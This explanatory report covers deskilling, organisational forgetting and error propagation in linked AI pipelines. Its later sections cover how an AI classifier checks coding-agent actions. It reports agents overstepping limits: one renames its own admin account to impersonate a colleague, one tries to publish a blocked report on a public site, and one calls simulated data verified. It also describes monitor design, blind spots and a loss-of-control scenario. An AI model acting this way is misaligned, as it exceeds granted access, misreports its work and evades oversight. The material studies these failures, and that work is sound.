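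The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the five women. Unusually high results often drop back towards the average by chance. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres, where the highest starting rates also fell the most.

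### Later studies of unassisted detection

Two larger studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years.

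| Study | Examinations compared | When doctors worked without AI | Unassisted detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1,443 | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norway | 3,274 | After the AI had gone | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| Japan | 4,712, half of them with AI | In some rooms, while using AI in others | No decline over three years |

The Norwegian figures count examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the result doesn't exclude a real loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary, since they measured detection after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish study measured it while doctors were still using AI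 on other days.

The Japanese study is stronger evidence against the Polish finding because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. But it lasted three years, and the experience doctors gained in that time could hide a loss of skill caused by the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

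A few months of AI use therefore seems unlikely to cause a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors, though they may look less carefully on days when the tool is off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. None of these studies followed doctors who had used AI for every examination for many years, which would be closer to the situation of Bainbridge's operators.

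### Skills that people never gain

Beginners who learn with a machine's help may never acquire the skill at all. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with a programming library that was new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which anyone who reviews AI-written code must be able to do.

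The trial assigned the assistant at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to weaker programmers choosing to use it. But the trial covered only one short task, and it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of working with the library.

School students show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to a tutor based on the AI model GPT-4 raised their scores on maths practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam that everyone took unaided, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the tutor was a success. A manager who judges junior staff by their AI-assisted work could make the same mistake.

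*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This evidence is weaker than that from the two trials because people chose whether to ask, and the weaker solvers may have asked more often.

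Training with AI can also improve people's skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, but the result is plausible. A tool that marks a polyp shows trainees what to look for while they do the rest of the examination themselves, whereas a coding assistant can write the whole program. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, similarly distinguishes AI that replaces practice from AI that complements it. Programmers who submit equally good AI-assisted work can differ greatly in what they have learned.

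Restoring a skill that staff have lost is usually easier than teaching one they never had, because people relearn things faster than they learned them the first time. An office can retrain adjusters who once worked by hand. If all its adjusters joined after the AI system arrived, it has to train them from the beginning, perhaps with nobody left to teach them. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

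### How an organisation forgets

An organisation can lose an ability even if none of its employees forgets anything, because people leave. If 15% of the adjusters who know the manual process leave each year, 44% remain after five years and 20% after ten. Meanwhile, the manual goes out of date and refers to screens that no longer exist. The office cancels the licence for its old software, and repair firms start sending their estimates straight to the AI system in a format that people can't easily read. Each of these changes saves money or time, but after enough of them the office can no longer return to the manual process.

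*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that found this out by accident. The firm used software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks things a company owns and uses for years, such as machines and buildings, and spreads the cost of each over its life. A $10,000 machine that lasts five years might be recorded as a cost of $2,000 a year. The calculation gets harder when the company sells part of an asset or changes its estimate of how long the asset will last.

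The software, which was not AI, worked well enough that the accountants relied on it for more than a decade. Management then dropped it during a major reorganisation. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not complete the task without it, which caused major problems for clients.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a self-reinforcing process. As workers rely more on the software, they and their managers become complacent. The workers then pay less attention to what the software is doing, do less to maintain their competence and check its output less carefully. Their skills erode, which makes them more dependent on the software. Workers and managers may not notice this, and the decision to drop the software suggests that these managers did not. The case shows that a firm can lose an ability it still believes it has, though a single case can't show how common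 the problem is.

### Over-reliance inside AI developers

Companies that develop AI could lose their understanding of the work meant to keep it safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The six reviewers looked for ways severe harm could happen anyway. One begins with over-reliance and does not require a misaligned model.

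In this scenario, teams first use a model for low-risk jobs such as documentation and simple software tests. It does well, so they give it more independence and check it less. It takes over tasks from senior engineers and eventually writes most of the new software or automates large parts of the company's AI research. Its work can include the software that tests new models for dangerous abilities. Engineers who did not write that software and no longer understand how it works may not notice when a test stops measuring what it should. The company could then approve a more capable model on the basis of a faulty test.

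Barrett and colleagues call this a functional loss of control. The model may be following its instructions, but people no longer understand the work well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. This resembles the accounting firm's problem, except that the company would be losing its understanding of the tools it uses to decide whether its models are safe.

The reviewers consider the scenario highly plausible unless a company has robust oversight. They base this judgement on brainstorming and on how organisations in other industries have drifted into failure. They had little contact with DeepMind and do not show that any team there has lost its understanding. Still, the conditions for such a loss exist in the industry, since Anthropic's engineers and researchers cannot read most of what their agents write.

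### When switching off is no longer practical

Bainbridge argued that the right response to a fault depends on what happens if the process stops. When stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut down automatically. An aircraft in the air can't stop, so a person or another machine has to keep it stable. A person can do this if there are several minutes to work out what is happening, but a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

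Most office work can stop for a while. Suppose the imaginary insurer receives 1,200 claims a day and has six adjusters, who can each work on claims for seven hours a day. Without the AI system, each claim takes 12 minutes, so they can decide 210 a day, or 17.5% of the total. They can easily cope with an outage of an hour or two, but after ten working days 9,900 claims are waiting. To keep up by hand, the office would need 35 adjusters.

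The insurer can still switch the system off if its adjusters can handle the claims that cannot wait. If 150 of the 1,200 claims come from families who have nowhere to live, six adjusters are enough to handle those, provided they can identify them without the system. Fallback capacity, the ability to carry on a function safely with the automated system off, can therefore mean doing only the essential part by hand. Switching off stops being practical when repairing the system would take longer than the function can wait and people can't do the essential part in the meantime.

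Once people can no longer take over a system's work, switching it off may do more harm than leaving it on, even though the off switch still works. A supervisor who finds a serious error then has a good reason not to act on it, so supervisors intervene less often even if they detect errors at the same rate.

The accounting firm shows that people may not notice this dependence, so an organisation has to look for it. One sign is that nobody remembers when the organisation last did a full day's work without the system. Another is that staff can do nothing during an outage except wait for the system to come back. The written procedure may name people who have left. The clearest sign is probably that managers keep running a version with a known serious fault because they have nothing to replace it with. A manager who says the office could always go back to working by hand should be able to say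 how many cases a day it could handle that way, and when someone last measured this.

### Whether the lost skills matter

People have given up many skills without much harm. Many drivers can no longer find their way without satellite navigation, but they still get where they are going. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, argues that firms have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation. He sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they do not understand well enough to respond to a failure. If a machine does the work better than people did and a second machine can take over if it fails, keeping people in practice may waste money.

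The strength of this argument depends on the backup. It must be able to do at least the essential work and start before the delay causes harm, and someone must have tested it with real work. It also should not fail at the same time as the main system. Suppose the main system fails on one day in 1,000, and the backup fails one time in 100 when the organisation needs it. If the failures are independent, the organisation has neither system on one day in 100,000. But if a fifth of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as an outage at a cloud provider that both depend on, it has neither on about one day in 4,800, or about 20 times as often. Adjusters with paper files would keep working through such an outage, so they may be a useful backup even if they are slower and less accurate.

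A backup also helps only if somebody knows that the main system has failed. Everyone notices when a claims system goes down, but they may not notice when it starts to underpay one kind of claim. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. It is therefore safer for an organisation to give up the ability to do the work than the ability to judge whether it is done well.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* treats the ability to oversee work and the ability to do it as inseparable, and asks whether the human overseer could still do the job without the AI. That is too strict as a general rule, since someone can check whether a weather forecast was right without being able to produce one. It is more reasonable where people can recognise an error only if they understand how the work is done. Programming may be one of those cases, because engineers who had used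 the AI assistant in Anthropic's trial were particularly bad at diagnosing errors.

A claim that an AI system outperforms people needs a comparison with how well people performed before it arrived. Once the system is in use, the obvious comparison is with the people who work alongside it, but they may have become worse since it arrived. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, which makes the tool look helpful. Before they had the tool, they found them in 28.4%. Without that earlier figure, nobody would have known about the fall, whatever caused it.

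## What changes when one system's output feeds directly into the next

When the imaginary insurance office connected its claims system to its payment system, customers got their money faster and the finance clerk stopped getting an evening list. The clerk had seen only names and amounts, but people who carry work from one step to the next also ask questions, mention doubts and remember similar cases that went wrong. All of this is lost when a direct link replaces those people with a message in a fixed format.

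### One claim, with people and without them

A customer might claim $6,000 for a kitchen floor ruined by water. The policy covers damage from a burst pipe, but not from one that has leaked for months. The plumber's letter reads "pipe behind sink failed, some old staining on boards". Somebody has to read the letter, classify the damage, decide whether to pay, and make the payment.

In an office where people do all four steps, a clerk reads the letter and notes "burst pipe, but see the remark about staining". The colleague who classifies claims isn't sure what the staining means, walks over to ask, and files the claim as sudden damage with a question mark. The adjuster sees the question mark and phones the plumber before deciding.

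When four AI systems do the same work, the first has to choose a cause from a list, and it chooses "burst pipe". The second classifies burst pipes as sudden damage. The third approves the claim because the policy covers sudden damage and $6,000 is below the limit, and the fourth pays it.

| Step | What people pass on | What the linked systems pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | "Burst pipe, but see the remark about staining" | Cause: burst pipe |
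| Classifying | Sudden damage, with a question mark | Category: sudden damage |
| Deciding | A decision, after a call to the plumber | Approved: $6,000 |
| Acting | The payment | The payment |

None of the four systems malfunctioned. The first gave a fair one-line summary of the letter, and the other three worked correctly from that summary. The remark about staining was lost because the form had no field for it.

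The colleague who classified the claim also checked the clerk's reading, since she had to understand the note to use it. No procedure mentions this check, so nobody will list it among what the office loses by linking the systems. The office also loses the person who knows both sides of a handover. A clerk who once worked in the adjusters' room knows that adjusters treat "burst pipe" as an established fact. If one team maintains the reading system and another the decision system, perhaps neither knows that "burst pipe" means "most likely cause" to the first team and "confirmed cause" to the second.

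This comparison overstates how reliable people are. Clerks mistype amounts, forget to pass on a question mark and copy a colleague's conclusion without reading the letter. A direct link at least eliminates the typing errors. Engineers can also add a field for doubts or send the whole letter to every system.

An AI model may repeat another model's mistake even when it has the evidence to answer correctly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a single handover between two models. The second model received the evidence it needed to answer a question, with or without the first model's answer. In 2,667 cases, it answered correctly without the first model's answer. When it also saw that answer, it got 297 of these cases (11.1%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. The researchers examined 82 of these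 wrong answers and found that 77 repeated the first model's specific mistake.

Labeling the message as unverified made no detectable difference, and neither did an instruction to put the evidence first. Telling the second model exactly where the error was helped most, while a general warning helped less. If this holds for insurance claims, "see the remark about staining" would help the next system much more than "confidence: 70%", although somebody would have to notice the staining before adding that note.

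The messages were also useful. When the first model was right, removing its message lowered the second model's accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. A filter that removes doubtful messages therefore helps only if more than about 66% of the messages it removes are wrong on one task, and more than about 94% on another. The main receiving model in these tests was a small one from 2024, but Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in four others.

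### How errors accumulate

If each step in a pipeline is right 98% of the time, the steps err independently, and no step corrects an earlier error, the share of items that are still correct after n steps is 0.98^n, or about 90% for five steps and 82% for ten. An office that processes 1,200 claims a day would get 24 wrong with one step and about 220 wrong with ten. To get 98% of claims right after ten steps, each step would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

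In practice, the steps' errors often share a cause. Suppose that 1% of documents are such poor scans that every step gets them wrong, and that the steps err independently on the rest, with each step still right 98% of the time overall. After ten steps, 89% of items are correct, compared with 82% if all errors were independent, because many of the errors fall on the same documents. However, a later step is least likely to notice an error on those documents.

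Later steps may also correct errors from earlier ones. If each step repairs half of the errors it receives and introduces errors into 2% of the correct items, accuracy falls to about 96% and stays there, because each step then repairs as many errors as it adds.

| Assumption | Correct after 5 steps | Correct after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 90% | 82% |
| Half of each step's errors come from the same 1% of documents | 94% | 89% |
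| Each step repairs half of the errors it receives | 96% | 96% |

The length of a pipeline matters less than whether its steps can correct errors in the work they receive. When people pass work to each other, they correct some errors without being asked, so an office that replaces them with AI systems may not realize it has lost those corrections. Even if it measures the accuracy of each system separately, the linked systems may make more errors than it expects.

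*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes AI agents that pass on an error they receive, agents that correct it, and agents that replace a correct answer with a wrong one. How often each happens depends on how the agents are organised. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. In the detailed records of the agents' work, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the results before combining them.

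A team of agents with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis. But on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A claims pipeline has the same kind of dependence as the planning tasks, though its steps may be much easier.

An organisation can estimate in advance where errors will spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions through teams of agents with and without a planted error, and measured how much each agent's output changed. They then combined these measurements along the path that messages take to predict which situations would let an error affect the final output most. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a prediction that ignored the team's structure.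 When the researchers gave extra evidence to the agent their method identified as the weak point, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, with 16% more text to process. The study used question-answering tasks and models from a single family, but an insurer could run the same kind of test on its own pipeline with old claims.

### Errors that become harder to see

A person at the end of a pipeline may examine every item and still catch few errors, because each step changes the form an error takes. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents that turned companies' financial filings into reports. The first extracted figures, the second calculated changes, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. Each later agent received only the text from the agent before it, without sources or any indication of confidence.

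In their example, the first agent reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. The third attributes the rise to supply problems, and the fourth approves the report as well reasoned. The reader therefore sees a consistent explanation rather than a single figure to check.

Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures just after the first step. They then asked an AI model without access to the filings to flag suspicious claims at each stage. It flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the first agent's output, 60.4% in the second's, 53.2% in the third's and 50.9% in the final report. A human reader might do better or worse, but would also find the altered figures harder to spot at later stages.

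They also compared two places for an automatic check that matched figures against reference data. With a check after every agent, 16.2% of the errors survived. With a check only at the end, 58.4% survived, compared with 60.7% with no check. The comparison was uneven, so it is weaker evidence for checking early than it appears. The early checks passed corrections to the next agent, but the final check could only flag errors because no agent remained to fix them. A final check that could send the report back would surely have done better. In the earlier experiment, a similar match against reference data still found 67.1% of the altered figures in the finished report.

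The early checks also lowered the quality of the reports, which scored 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with the final check only. This was mostly because agents removed wrong figures without adding the right ones. Still, a figure is easiest to compare with its source before later steps turn it into something else. In the insurance office, the best time to notice the staining is before anybody has reduced the letter to a category.

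### An approval that reaches further than intended

Connecting systems used to take a separate programming project for each pair, but common standards have made it much easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a shared format for reaching tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent, introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers exchange tasks and results. Companies that use these standards still have to decide what each approval covers.

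Suppose a manager at the insurance office allows an email agent to update customer records, expecting it to change addresses and phone numbers. The records also hold bank details, and the payment system sends money to whatever account is listed. A fraudster writes in a customer's name to report a new account, the agent updates the record, and the $6,000 for the kitchen goes to the fraudster. The manager approved changes to records, and an adjuster may have approved the claim, but nobody approved paying a stranger. An auditor who checks each step separately will find that every action had a valid permission.

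A closely related weakness, which computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, occurs when a program with broad powers uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Here, the email agent could change a record that the fraudster could not. The more systems a request passes through, the harder it is to tell who the last one is acting for.

An agent can overstep in this way even when no fraudster is involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back. The agent needed chat access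 to send a message, but its administrator login also let it rename accounts.

Such cases seem to be a small part of reported failures. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) classified 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, and six of them (4%) involved permissions that grew through the use of tools. But the collection includes only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and an action that each system had permission to take may not look like a failure to anyone.

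### Why people cannot step in in time

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling are bound to have occasional serious accidents, however careful their operators are. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with little chance to pause or use a substitute. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since most mistakes can be corrected later. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how its parts affect each other.

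A person can intervene successfully if they understand the problem before it does harm. Complex interactions make the problem take longer to understand, and tight coupling makes the harm happen sooner. Perrow also argued that managers find it hard to organise the same staff for both, because complex interactions call for people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling calls for a fast response that everyone has rehearsed.

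Direct links push an office towards both properties. The finance clerk's evening list provided slack, because a wrong approval made at ten in the morning sat there for hours, and an adjuster who had second thoughts over lunch could still ring the clerk. Once the systems are linked, the money leaves within minutes. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. Four systems form 6 pairs and ten form 45, and the systems in any pair might affect each other in a way that nobody planned.

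Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control have challenged Perrow's conclusion. They found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents, by training constantly and having several people watch the same thing. This safety depends on having many skilled people close to the work, but organisations often link systems so they can employ fewer of them.

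The next two cases are about how tightly linking automated systems affects people's chances of intervening. Both involved conventional software that followed fixed rules, and AI caused neither.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the failure and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

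Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, and nobody retested it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the program's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

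When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned on Power Peg and kept sending orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the program sending them. In its announcement of the case, the SEC said that the program sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers. It traded more than 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

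From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's own systems sent staff 97 emails that named the program and included the words "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Staff could tell that something was badly wrong but not what. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a natural step since it was the latest change, but those servers then turned on Power Peg as well.

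Knight had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened, but nobody was looking at the evidence. Once trading began at 9:30, everyone was paying attention to the problem, but there was almost no time to respond. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, staff tried to repair the program while it kept trading.

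### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) undid each other's work, and many of the company's cloud services in its Northern Virginia region failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A computer reaches DynamoDB by looking up the service's name in the internet's address system, which returns a list of numerical addresses.

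One AWS program regularly produced a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program installed the lists. That night, one copy was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. While it worked, another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then replaced the new list with its old one, which the other copy deleted as outdated. This left DynamoDB's name with no addresses, and the programs could not repair the error themselves.

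Checking a list before installing it is sensible, and so is deleting old lists. The failure required an unlucky order of events, and an engineer who examined either copy alone would have found it working as its designers intended.

| Time (US Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB becomes unreachable |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
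| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new work and start restarting the system that manages AWS's servers |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off an automatic response that was removing working equipment |
| 2:20 pm | AWS counts the event as over |

Almost 12 of the AWS outage's 14 and a half hours came after engineers had fixed the original fault. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic health check tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, wrongly marked working equipment as failed, and took it out of service. The outage also disrupted outside companies' services, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

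A smaller failure that night resembles the kitchen claim. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass one component if that component stopped responding. The component kept responding, but with invalid answers. The site accepted them and so blocked legitimate customers from managing their support cases. A safeguard that triggers only when the previous system stops responding does not catch a wrong answer in the right format.

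AWS's engineers did much better than Knight's staff. They found the cause in 50 minutes, slowed the incoming work and turned off automation that was making things worse. AWS then switched off the two address programs worldwide until it could correct them. People can rescue a tightly coupled system if they understand it well and the damage does not become permanent while they work. An unreachable database is usually still intact when it comes back, whereas Knight could not take back its trades.

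### What studies of AI agents have found

When conventional software fails, it often stops or shows an error message. A language model given faulty input tends to write something fluent anyway. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of AI agents, found that failed runs often finish with no clear sign of an error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave a confident probability because its later stages had not checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the different roles in a pipeline can also hide critical information before anyone sees the output.

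Most research on these failures starts from a taxonomy that Mert Cemri and co-authors published in 2025, based on more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks. It sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: poor design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Misalignment includes two failures that the clerk and her colleague avoided: not passing on information another agent needs, and not asking for information that is missing.

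Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the original error, which a label such as "weak checking" doesn't identify. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions on the web. In the main set, the typical error entered within the first fifth of the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 60 of these no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent even mentioned the problem. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

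Handovers between agents caused some of these failures directly. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that answered never received the original question.

These figures come only from failed runs. Runs in which agents noticed contrary evidence and recovered would not be in the sample, so the 72% can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. An AI model also did the labelling, and the researchers had no human labels for most of what it recorded. Another finding does not depend on the labelling. In 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, the AI model supplier's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and someone reading only the answers could not have known this.

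Little of this evidence comes from real deployments. The experiments by Gong, Singh and Pawar, Kim, Yu and their colleagues all took place in test environments, as did the runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Paul and Nandy's 150 incidents are closer to practice, but 97 come from the public records of open-source projects and only 53 from a small number of companies. None of these studies counts how many items a working pipeline handled, so their results can't show how often one fails.

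In 51% of the incidents Paul and Nandy studied, the system kept producing wrong output while every automatic health check passed. These failures took 4.2 days on average to discover, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through later ones. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document search index with a different AI model from the one that processed users' queries. The search still returned documents, but they were irrelevant, and the next component wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

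*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the closest look at a single working system, a personal assistant that Wei Wu runs as a set of about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic indicators showed nothing wrong. Some lasted 13 hours and others up to 60 days. In one, the system mistakenly saved a web service's error page where the next step looked for news. The language model turned the error messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the analysis went out in a routine digest. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

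The system had 4,286 automated tests, and they caught almost none of these failures. People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something wrong. Wu selected only silent failures, which automated tests had by definition missed at first, so the 70% doesn't mean that people are better than tests at finding errors in general. People also had a reason to read this system's output, because it sent messages to someone who wanted them. The pipeline for the kitchen claim ends in a payment, so the first person to notice a mistake may be a customer who was overpaid by $6,000.

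## Whether AI systems can check other AI systems in place of people

An organisation with too few people to check its AI systems can use another AI system, an AI reviewer, to check their output or actions. An AI reviewer can examine every action at any hour without becoming less thorough over time. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check blocked far more of them than the human testers did. But doing better than inattentive people is a low standard, and an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

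### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of that automated check. Reading a file goes unchecked because it changes nothing, and edits to the project's own files go unchecked because the developer can see and undo them later. A classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, checks commands, internet access and changes outside the project folder.

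The classifier first gives a bare yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it considers the same action again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured the results on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial leaks missed |
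|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, which makes the tool bearable to use. But it reviews only blocked actions, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed, and it releases some that the first stage rightly stopped.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. This protects against persuasive but mistaken explanations, such as an agent's argument that it is allowed to delete a database when it isn't, and against web pages containing instructions meant to mislead the classifier. But if an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

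More than 20 default rules cover what to block, such as destroying or leaking data, switching off security logs, and skipping the review of shared systems. The classifier also has to decide whether the user asked for the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project's code, and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

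When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so whatever it does looks as if a person had authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the handover and reviews the second agent's actions when it reports back.

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. After repeated blocks, auto mode returns all approvals to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But if the classifier wrongly allows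 an action, no person checks it before it happens.

The 17% in the table is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so they leave out overstepping that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those cases. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the current rate may be different.

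In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Careful users have an advantage that a better classifier may not remove, because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepts that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who actually read every request.

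### The record in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when users could still choose whether to use auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Unrequested harm was also less common with auto mode at every other level of severity tested.

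These are shares of flagged sessions, which may differ greatly from shares of all sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. The safety systems flag all of the harmful sessions, plus 937 harmless ones with manual approval and 2,562 harmless ones with auto mode. Serious harm then appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions, although the two modes are equally safe. If the systems instead flag fewer harmless sessions in auto mode than with manual approval, auto mode's real advantage is larger than the published one. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

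Users also chose their own mode. Early adopters of auto mode may have been more experienced or kept their agents away from live databases. They may equally have given their agents longer and riskier tasks, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

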